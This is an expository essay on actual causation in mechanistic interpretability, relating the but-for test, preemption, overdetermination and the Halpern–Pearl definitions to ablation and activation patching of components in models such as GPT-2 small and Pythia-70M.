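# Actual causation, preemption and overdetermination in explaining single outputs of neural networks

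## What it means to ask for the cause of one output

Actual causation, which philosophers also call token causation, is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it caused. The claim that one man's smoking caused his cancer is a claim of actual causation. It may be false if his cancer came from asbestos, even though smoking causes cancer in general. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have long disagreed about what makes such claims true.

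When a language model answers a prompt, a researcher may want to know which parts of the network caused that particular answer. The usual method is to remove a part and check whether the answer changes. Lawyers call this the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails when removing a cause leaves the answer unchanged because another part produces it instead, and researchers have found such backup parts in trained networks.

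### How a transformer produces one token

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, like most language models. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still often use it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They called this task indirect object identification.

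The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of 768 numbers. That vector starts a running sum, the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Twelve layers then add to the sum in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. If x is the residual stream that enters a layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's heads, the stream after the attention step is

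x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

and the MLP reads this new sum and adds a vector of its own. After the last layer, a rescaling step and a matrix turn the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits. A margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Some attention heads in the late layers raise the right name's logit by copying the name to the final position.

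### The forward pass as a causal model

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables and, for each variable, a function (its mechanism) that determines its value from the values of the others. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, exactly one assignment of values satisfies all the mechanisms. An intervention on a variable replaces its mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

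A single pass through a network fits this definition. The variables are the activations, the values that parts of the network take on a given run, and the mechanisms are the layer computations. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues write out in full, each hidden neuron's mechanism takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces a negative total with zero. For GPT-2 small, one could treat the output of each attention head at each position as a variable. The prompt is then what the literature on causation calls the context. Given the prompt, the equations determine every other value. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) makes the general point that this defines the actual world in which one evaluates causal claims.

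*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls neural networks complete causal graphs, because the graph accounts for how any valid input becomes an output. Someone investigating a house fire has no such graph. A researcher studying a network can read every activation exactly, set it to any value and run the rest again. Geiger and colleagues grant that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system. Two people who disagree about whether an attention head caused the answer "Mary" may therefore agree on the result of every experiment that either could run. They disagree about which rule to use to decide, from those results, what counts as a cause. Of the several candidate rules, the best known is the definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

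An analyst can choose whole layers, heads, single neurons or learned features (directions in activation space that a separate method identifies) as the model's variables. "Component" here means any of these. A verdict about a head may not hold for the neurons or features inside it.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its activation and letting everything after it run as usual. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Every sentence in the indirect-object task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would still have carried that clue.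 Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt.

In activation patching, the experimenter chooses that other prompt carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation pasted in, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Pasting in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead reveal the components that register the language. The second prompt therefore determines which contrast the experiment explains, in this case why the model answers "Rome" rather than "Paris". Patching can't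 reveal components that respond to both prompts in the same way, even if the answer depends heavily on them. For example, if the experimenter swaps the roles of Mary and John, no patch will reveal the components that make the answer a name.

Patching can go in two directions. Call the normal prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, to see whether the answer breaks. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, to see whether the answer comes back. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe noising as the current default for measuring importance. In their notation Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on prompt a when component M has the value it takes on prompt a′. With a as the clean prompt and a′ as the corrupted one, the two measurements are

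noising: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that reads from two earlier components, A and B. If C needs a signal from both, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one restores nothing. If a signal from either is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still suffices, but denoising either one restores the answer. Noising one component at a time applies the but-for test to a network, and in this second case the test identifies neither A nor B as a cause.

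Transformers add a further complication because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress, the residual stream lets information bypass any component. Patching one head changes only that head's term in the stream's sum at that point, but every later component reads the altered sum and may change its own output in response. The experimenter therefore measures the head's lost contribution plus all those responses.

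### Which outcome, and what to do about chance

"The answer" can mean that "Mary" had the highest logit of all tokens, or that it beat "John" by a certain margin. The choice affects which components count as causes. In an invented example, two heads each add 2 logits to Mary's margin over John and the rest of the network contributes −1, so the margin is 3, with no other token in contention. Removing either head alone leaves a margin of 1, and the answer is still "Mary". Removing both leaves a margin of −1, and the answer becomes "John". If the outcome is the top token, neither head passes the but-for test and the case is one of overdetermination. If the outcome is the size of the margin, both heads pass, because removing either one reduces the margin by exactly 2.

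Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the margin for exploratory work. A top-token measure can miss components whose real contributions fall short of the threshold, and it can attribute the whole effect to the one component that happened to push the output past it. Probabilities can also distort the size of an effect, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. For example, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts and found that the last token of the subject looked more important by probability than by logit difference.

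The margin has a drawback for listing causes, though. Causes in the ordinary sense are causes of events, and "the margin was 3.00" is an event that would not have occurred if the margin had been even slightly different. Almost any change in the network would shift the margin at least slightly, so almost every component would count as a but-for cause. One can set a threshold ("the margin was at least 2"), but then overdetermination returns.

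Even the success rate depends on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report. Different scoring may explain the gap, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both.

Chance also affects the output, because chatbots usually do not return the most probable token every time. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) separates the production of each token into two steps. First, the network deterministically computes a probability for every token. Then a program draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw, and at temperature zero the output is, at least approximately, a deterministic function of the prompt.

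At higher temperatures, one can treat the draw in two ways. Taken literally, the draw is also deterministic. A generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the program goes down a fixed list of tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds that number. The number is then part of the context. Suppose "Mary" comes first on the list with a probability of 0.49, and ablating some head lowers this to 0.45. If the generator had supplied 0.40, the output would be "Mary" with or without the head, but if it had supplied 0.47, the output would be "Mary" only with the head. Whether the head made a difference therefore has a definite answer, but that answer depends on the order of the list. Beckers prefers to idealise the draw as genuinely random. A different prompt then yields only a distribution over possible outputs, and "would the answer have changed?" may have no yes-or-no answer.

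Circuit research mostly avoids the problem by measuring logits or probabilities, which the network computes before a token is sampled. This explains why "Mary" was the most probable token, but not why it was the one sampled.

### One answer and the average answer

Most of this research has also been about tasks, with single answers serving as data points. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, write the usual score for a connection e between components as an average over a dataset D of prompts q:

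score(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ over q in D of [ L(M(q | do(e ← e′))) − L(M(q)) ]

Here M is the model, L is a measure such as the margin, and do(e ← e′) means replacing the value e carries with a corrupted one. The same formula works for a head.

Suppose that a head adds 4 logits to the right name on half the prompts, which is enough to decide the answer, and adds nothing on the other half. Its average contribution is 2 logits, though it doesn't contribute 2 logits on any prompt. The head matters for the task, but it caused the answer on only half the prompts, and we can't tell from the average which half a given prompt belongs to.

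The example is invented, but averages do merge different computations in practice. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. They ran a standard method for finding a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when experimenters ablate the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with the circuit's components ablated. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. A reader could not tell from the merged circuit's good scores that it combined two mechanisms.

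Circuits also vary within a single task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. On the indirect-object task, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small's circuits divide according to which name comes first. When the correct name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and a later head copies it. When it comes first, as "Mary" does in the example above, that cue is missing, and the same copying head receives different signals. An explanation that stopped at the copying head would therefore give the same cause for both name orders, while one that included the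 signals reaching that head would give different causes.

Different circuits can reflect the same causes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, taken from five Pythia models. Their structure varied with how common the tokens were, but they were largely interchangeable. Repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency also returned different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the search method, which picks one of many subgraphs that would work equally well. A circuit traced from one prompt may therefore not be the definitive list of that answer's causes.

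Single prompts are also harder to study. With a budget of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, Wu and Barez recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the indirect-object dataset as a whole, but less than 50% on average when they searched prompt by prompt. They attribute the difficulty to noisy gradient estimates and to scoring connections one at a time, which ignores how they combine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, finding a circuit for each input and then keeping the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. The hypothetical head that matters half the time would be kept at a threshold of 50% and dropped at 60%, so varying the threshold would at least show that its role is inconsistent.

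### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Studying a single prompt avoids the problem with averages, but not the problem of backup causes. Philosophers discuss backup causes using three versions of a standard story about two children who throw rocks at a bottle.

In an example of early preemption, Suzy throws a rock that breaks a bottle. Billy is ready to throw if she does not, but he sees her throw and lowers his arm. Two equations model this case. Billy throws if and only if Suzy does not, and the bottle breaks if either throws.

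In late preemption both children throw. Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. The model now needs variables for the hits as well as the throws. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers has not hit, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits.

In symmetric overdetermination, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it alone. A model of this case needs only one equation, in which the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws.

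In all three versions, the bottle still breaks if Suzy's throw is removed. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the but-for test fails in cases of preemption and overdetermination because changing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged. Yet in both preemption cases, nearly everyone judges that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy did not. People disagree about the symmetric case, where some call each throw a cause and others say only the two together are a cause.

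The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 work is the source of the modern counterfactual theory, held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, as Mueller notes. He also counted a chain of dependences as causation, which makes Suzy's throw a cause in early preemption. Billy has already lowered his arm by the time her rock is in the air, so the breaking depends on the rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw. In late preemption there is no such chain, because Billy's rock is in the air too and the breaking does not depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight.

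Philosophers often draw such cases as neuron diagrams, in which circles fire or stay silent, arrows show stimulation, and lines with dotted ends show inhibition. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces a diagram of early preemption from a book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. In a transformer, two heads that both copy "Mary", each strongly enough to determine the answer, would be a case of overdetermination. A head that stays silent because an earlier head has already done the copying would be a case of early preemption. Late preemption is harder to apply to a transformer, since the residual stream adds up all contributions and none arrives after the effect has already occurred. GPT-2 small contains backup heads, which take over the copying when experimenters ablate the usual ones. Which kind of case they are depends on what they were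 doing in the normal run.

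## The view that dependence on single components is enough

Most researchers who look for causes inside a network ablate or patch one component at a time and measure how the output changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of causal interpretability, calls this change the component's indirect effect. On the simplest view of causation in networks, a component is a cause of the output if its indirect effect is large enough.

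There are good reasons to hold this view. Researchers can intervene on a network exactly and with little compute, whereas Mueller points out that many rival theories of causation arose because counterfactuals are so hard to observe in settings like clinical trials. Testing GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time takes 144 extra runs per prompt, while testing every combination would take about 10⁴³.

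Effects in networks are also graded, so removing a component that is only partly redundant should still change the margin, even when the top token stays the same. Mueller, the practice's best-known critic, concedes that the contributions of components with the same effect usually add up, and in 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Interactions between components also shrink when the two prompts are very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word (a rank correlation of 0.996). On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium, however, the correlation was only 0.15.

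### Dependence and chains of dependence

The philosophical basis for the practice is Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which defines causal dependence as the but-for relation between two events that both happened. To work out what would have happened without an event, Lewis considers the possible worlds that lack it but otherwise most resemble ours. He rules out reasoning backwards from effects to causes. For example, if a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. Interventions on a network satisfy this rule automatically, because overwriting a head's output leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

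His full definition also counts chains of dependence as causation, which makes causation transitive: if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. (Mueller dates the chains to 1986, but they are already in the 1973 paper.)

*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) gives an example with the same structure as Suzy's throw in early preemption. A trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The chain of dependence runs from the shot through the bullet in flight to the death, and it holds only because backward reasoning is banned. If the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the trainee would still have fired, so the supervisor would still have held back and the victim would have lived.

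Lewis's chains of dependence don't identify a cause in cases of symmetric overdetermination, which he set aside because he had no firm opinions about them. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, think this is too lenient. When two rocks break a window at once, they argue, the breaking surely has a cause, but neither throw is a cause under simple dependence or Lewis's chains. They consider simple dependence refuted, although they note that Coady defended it in 2004.

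### Influence on how an effect occurs

Lewis revised the theory because of late preemption, in which Billy's rock is already in the air when Suzy's hits the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have shattered, but a moment later and slightly differently. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) therefore considers how and when an effect occurs as well as whether it does. One event influences another if a substantial range of small changes to the first would have produced different changes in the second.

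In his best example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who always obey the senior officer. The soldiers would have advanced if either had kept quiet. But only the major influenced what they did, because they would have retreated if he had shouted "Retreat!", while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

This version of Lewis's theory fits networks best, and it requires testing several alternative values for a component, whereas a single ablation tests only one. If two heads both copy "Mary" and either is enough, zeroing one may barely change the output. Replacing that head's activation with its activation from a prompt where it copies "John" may change the output a lot, because the head then promotes "John" instead.

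The difficulty is that almost everything influences almost everything else. A poisoned man's dinner slows the poison and so slightly changes his death, and a distant planet's gravity slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis replies that we may ignore very small differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. He recognizes that Suzy's throw might also make only a very small difference if Billy's rock was close behind and very similar, so in that case he compares the two throws. Altering Suzy's throw would change the shattering far more than altering Billy's would, so hers is much more of a cause.

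Jonathan Schaffer's *Causation, Influence, and Effluence* argues against the revised theory that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Its example of causation without influence is Pam, who electrocutes Vic by pressing a button. Goh's *Degrees of Causation* (2020) argues that influence doesn't properly capture our judgments about which of two events was more of a cause, which matters for anyone who reads effect sizes as degrees of causal responsibility. Hitchcock observes that the theory's verdict depends on which alterations we consider too remote to take seriously. A researcher faces the same choice when picking the prompts to patch from.

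### Redundant causes that single ablations miss

The first of Mueller's two complaints about the ordinary practice concerns redundancy. Suppose neurons A₁ and A₂ both feed a neuron B whose response levels off. Either alone raises B to 0.95, and together they raise it to 0.99. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is his.) Removing one lowers B by 0.04, and removing both lowers it by 0.99. Someone who tests neurons one at a time could conclude that neither matters much. The two neurons needn't detect the same thing. If B predicts country names, one might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, and their effects could still be nearly identical on a narrow set of prompts.

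Rocks rarely hit a bottle simultaneously, but Mueller expects redundancy to be common in networks because a layer contains many neurons that act at once. He also notes that engineers can prune trained models or distil them into smaller ones without much loss of performance. This is evidence of spare capacity in general, but it doesn't show how often the parts that produce a particular answer are redundant.

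He treats backup heads as cases of preemption, and says that ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup until someone removed the first. But if the backup takes over completely, removing the first cause doesn't change the output, so ablation misses that cause too. And if the backup was idle, it's correct to leave it off the list of causes, just as it's correct to say that Billy didn't break the bottle. A researcher needs to know about the backup to predict what the network will do after damage, but to explain this answer, they mainly need a test that doesn't miss the component that produced it.

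Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, by ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example that supports using more kinds of single intervention. Two nodes copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. A circuit containing just one node reproduces the normal output perfectly, so comparing normal outputs doesn't distinguish it from the full circuit. Switching off that node does, because the one-node circuit then fails while the full circuit still works. The paper also cautions that finding a sufficient set of interventions for a large network, where redundancy may vary with context, is still an open problem.

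Injection also has a drawback for explaining a single answer, because it shows that a component could have produced the answer but not that it did. Billy's throw likewise could have broken the bottle but didn't.

### Why dependence does not carry along a chain

Mueller's second complaint is that dependence isn't transitive. He uses a case that Hitchcock took from a draft by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, yet the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

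A simple numerical example has the same structure. Let component A have the value 2, let B copy A, and let the output margin be 3 + B − A, which equals 3. Setting B to zero lowers the margin to 1, so the margin depends on B, and B depends entirely on A. But setting A to zero also sets B to zero, and the margin stays at 3.

Lewis accepted that the boulder-like event in such cases is a cause. He says that when one side makes a move and the other side's countermove wins the battle, the first move did cause the victory, and that historians reason this way when they trace chains of events. Hitchcock has a good reply. In the boulder case the chain is obvious, but we still deny that the boulder caused the survival. In the assassin case we can find the chain only by imagining that a bullet vanishes, yet we have no doubt that the trainee's shot caused the death. So chains of dependence probably don't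 guide our judgments.

Dependence does carry along many chains, such as one billiard ball hitting another. Joseph Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* (2016), works out when it must. Suppose X₂ depends on X₁ and X₃ depends on X₂, in the but-for sense. His first result says that X₃ depends on X₁ if there is an alternative value of X₁ that changes X₂ to some new value, and if setting both variables to these new values changes X₃. He proves that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. His second result gives two requirements that together guarantee it:

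- for every value X₂ can take, some value of X₁ would produce it
- X₂ lies on every causal path from X₁ to X₃

The boulder example fails the second requirement, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as making him duck. In an example that fails the first, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb goes off. The bite determined which hand he used, and the explosion depended on his pressing the detonator, but no change to the bite would have stopped him pressing it.

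Mueller argues that neural networks are unlikely to meet either set of conditions. He says that so many neurons feed into B that A alone is unlikely to determine its value. This argument is weak for a single prompt, because Halpern's conditions apply to a fixed context, and once the prompt has fixed all the other inputs, any setting of A gives B a definite value. The number of parallel paths is the more serious problem. A neuron can reach another neuron two layers later through every neuron in between, and the number of routes grows exponentially with distance. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries A's signal around B. Effects along different routes can cancel, as they do in the numerical example.

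Mueller makes an exception for bottlenecks, such as the entire residual stream at the end of a layer, through which everything must pass. But dependence can fail to carry over even through a bottleneck. In the dog bite example, every path from the bite to the explosion runs through the pressing of the button, yet the explosion doesn't depend on the bite. Similarly, a head might change the residual stream only in ways that don't affect the output.

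None of this shows how often dependence fails to carry over along a chain in real networks. Halpern stresses that his second pair of requirements isn't necessary, since effects along several paths may well not cancel. Mueller is still right to advise reading each link in a circuit as a claim about its two ends and testing separately whether the first component affects the output.

### The succession feature in Pythia-70M

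Mueller's own experiment shows what a researcher can miss by measuring only the final output. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The components of their circuit were sparse features, which a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's activations. They found two mechanisms, one that copies earlier parts of the list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second included a feature in the layer 3 attention output that had no incoming connections in the circuit, so the circuit did not show how the model computed "next item" from the text.

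Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the next-token prediction. Testing nearly 600,000 features individually would have been too slow, so he used gradients to estimate the effect of setting each one to zero and kept those with an estimate above 0.4. The new circuit had features in layer 0 that detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 that detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 that detect increasing sequences. A parallel route went from features that detect commas in general to features that detect commas inside lists of numbers. These detectors were missing from the original circuit.

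The case is a strong argument for measuring intermediate outcomes but weaker evidence of non-transitivity. The detectors may have had an effect on the final prediction that was too small to pass the original cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.4 on a feature's activation isn't comparable with one on a token's log-probability. The case also involves only one feature, with labels that Mueller assigned by inspection. His remedy kept the practice of estimating the effect of one component at a time and changed only the outcome he measured.

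Keeping every such local link would make circuits unreadable. Mueller's circuit also contained features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected the particular texts in his dataset. He suggests using more varied data and keeping the links that shorten the explanation most. Researchers who only want to edit or prune a model may not need the intermediate links.

### Graded effects and thresholds

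Mueller anticipates the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search tractable. He answers that the missed causes may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

The other objection is that these puzzles concern causes that either happen or don't, while networks are continuous. Mueller agrees that graded measures make partial causes easier to handle, but the problems remain. In the numerical example above, A has an effect of 2 on B and B has an effect of 2 on the margin, yet A's effect on the margin is zero. He adds that researchers usually turn graded measurements into a yes-or-no list by keeping only the components whose effects exceed some threshold.

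He still concludes that counterfactual theories are enough for interpreting networks, provided that researchers interpret the theories correctly and test combinations of components where they can. He considers several alternatives and finds each harder to apply. Theories based on regularities, for instance, risk confusing causes with correlations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes a similar position, accepting that an unchanged output doesn't prove a component had no role but treating this as a practical difficulty that every interventionist theory faces.

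Thresholds bring the binary problem back. Lowering the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.03 adds neurons A₁ and A₂ to the list of B's causes, though the network has not changed. Lewis's permission to neglect negligible differences is also a threshold, and it works for distant planets because nobody thinks they cause bottles to break. In a network, a small effect could mean that a component is irrelevant, or that it is important but other components can compensate for its loss.

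Reporting the effect sizes without a cutoff would remove the arbitrary threshold but not this ambiguity. A₁ would score 0.04, the same as an unrelated neuron that contributes 0.04 and has no backup. If either A₁ or A₂ alone were enough to raise B to 0.99, each would score zero.

Measurements on GPT-2 small suggest that the traces can be very faint. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task. The margin, originally 2.57 logits, changed by only 0.28, so a cutoff of 0.3 would have excluded these heads even as a group. When they ranked heads by single ablations, a randomly chosen one of the eight known backup heads outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup may leave no trace at all, because measurements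 of single components in the intact network can be identical for the backup and for an irrelevant component.

The direct remedy is to change several components together, which gives up the claim that dependence on single components is enough. This is feasible for small groups of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models, on the grounds that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role. For a whole network, a researcher needs a rule for choosing which other components to change or hold fixed.

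## The Halpern–Pearl view: hold other components fixed, then test

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation provides such a rule. It keeps the but-for test and lets the analyst hold other variables fixed while changing the candidate cause. Halpern and Pearl published the original version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposed a third, the modified definition, which is the simplest of the three and the easiest to apply to a network because it holds other variables only at the values they had in the actual run.

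### The three conditions

Every verdict is relative to a causal model and a context, which for a network means a choice of components and a prompt. Let X = x be the candidate cause, meaning one or more components with their actual activations. Let φ be the outcome, such as "Mary is the top token". The expression [X ← x′]φ means that φ would hold if someone set X to x′ and let everything after it run as usual, and ¬φ means that φ is false. Under the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

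- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual run.
- AC2: for some set W of other variables, with actual values w, and some alternative x′, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2, the main condition, allows the analyst to change the candidate cause X, freeze any other variables at their actual values, and check whether the outcome disappears. The frozen set W is called the witness, and one witness for which the outcome disappears is enough. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

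When W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes a cause under this definition as a but-for cause conditional on something that was actually true.

### Suzy's throw and a primary head

For late preemption, the model records whether Suzy and Billy throw (ST and BT), whether their rocks hit (SH and BH) and whether the bottle shatters (BS), with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

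SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, otherwise 0

Both children throw, so SH is 1 and BH is 0. Removing Suzy's throw alone would change BH to 1, but AC2 allows us to hold BH at its actual value of 0. With ST = 0 and BH = 0 the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails this test because the bottle would survive without it only if we held SH at 0, and SH is actually 1.

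A small invented network has the same feature. A primary head P writes 3 to the margin, and a backup head B responds to whatever P leaves undone:

P = 3

B = 0.8 × max(0, 3 − P)

Y = P + B

P ranges from 0 to 3 and B from 0 to 2.4. Y is the margin, and the answer is right if Y is above 1.

| Intervention | P | B | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | right |
| Ablate P | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | right |
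| Ablate P, freeze B | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| Raise B to its maximum | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | right |

Ablating P alone doesn't break the answer, and neither does any smaller change to P, because the margin never falls below 2.4. Ablating P while holding B at its actual value of 0 reduces the margin to 0. P is therefore an actual cause of the right answer, with B as the witness.

B's output of 0 is not a cause of the right answer, because B can only add to the margin. B and P are not a joint cause either, because P meets AC2 alone and AC3 therefore excludes the pair. This verdict depends on which values B can take. If B could also write −3, setting it to that value would bring the margin to 0, and B's actual value of 0 would count as a cause. An analyst therefore has to decide which values are genuine alternatives before testing for causes.

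### Two heads that are each enough

Now suppose that two independent heads each write 2, the margin is their sum and the threshold is still 1. Ablating either head leaves a margin of 2. Freezing the other head makes no difference, because it would have stayed at 2 anyway. Only ablating both heads changes the answer, so under the modified definition the pair is a joint cause and each head is part of a cause.

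Halpern sees an advantage in this. In his example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Under the modified definition, each is a cause by itself if the fire needed both, but only the two together are a cause if either would have been enough. The earlier definitions call the lightning and the match separate causes either way, so they don't distinguish the two cases. Halpern adds that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the modified definition.

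The alternatives a model allows can still change what counts as part of a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone saves Bob, so Julie is the cause and Jane isn't part of it. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, saving Bob requires changing both doses, and Jane becomes part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status shouldn't depend on what Julie might have done instead.

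The choice of ablation can create this problem in a network. Suppose one head writes 1 and another writes 2, with the threshold at 1 as before. Under zero ablation, removing the stronger head leaves a margin of 1, which isn't enough, so that head is the only cause. Now suppose we use mean ablation, and the stronger head's average is 1 while the weaker head's is 0. Replacing either head alone leaves a margin of 2, and replacing both leaves 1. The weaker head is now part of a cause, even though the actual run is the same.

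A verdict about heads can also change when the analyst adds neurons to the causal model. Suppose the margin is the larger of two heads' outputs, max(P₁, P₂), and both heads write 2. In a causal model with only the heads and the margin, the pair is a joint cause. But the network might compute the maximum as a sum of three neurons: max(0, P₁ − P₂), max(0, P₂ − P₁) and the smaller of the two outputs. On this prompt the first two neurons output 0. If we freeze them there and ablate either head, the sum falls to 0, so in this more detailed model each head is a cause by itself. Halpern gives a forest-fire example with the same structure and defends the result, arguing that including such variables shows that we care about how the outcome came about, as well as whether it did.

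### The original and updated definitions

The earlier definitions also let the analyst set other variables to values they did not have. For example, the analyst can show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy never threw. The definitions must restrict such changes, because supposing that Suzy never threw would otherwise make Billy's throw a cause too.

Halpern and Pearl therefore split AC2 into two parts. Divide all the variables into W and a remainder Z that includes X. Part (a) says that, for some values w and x′, the outcome fails:

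[X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

Part (b) requires that restoring X also restores the outcome, even if the analyst resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values z. For every subset Z′ of Z,

[X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ

Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause because it fails part (b). If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, resetting BH to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle intact.

A case from Hopkins and Pearl prompted the update. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In fact A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The updated definition also requires part (b) to hold for every subset of the changes to W. If only C's action is changed, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, because B still doesn't shoot, so A's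 loading is no longer a cause.

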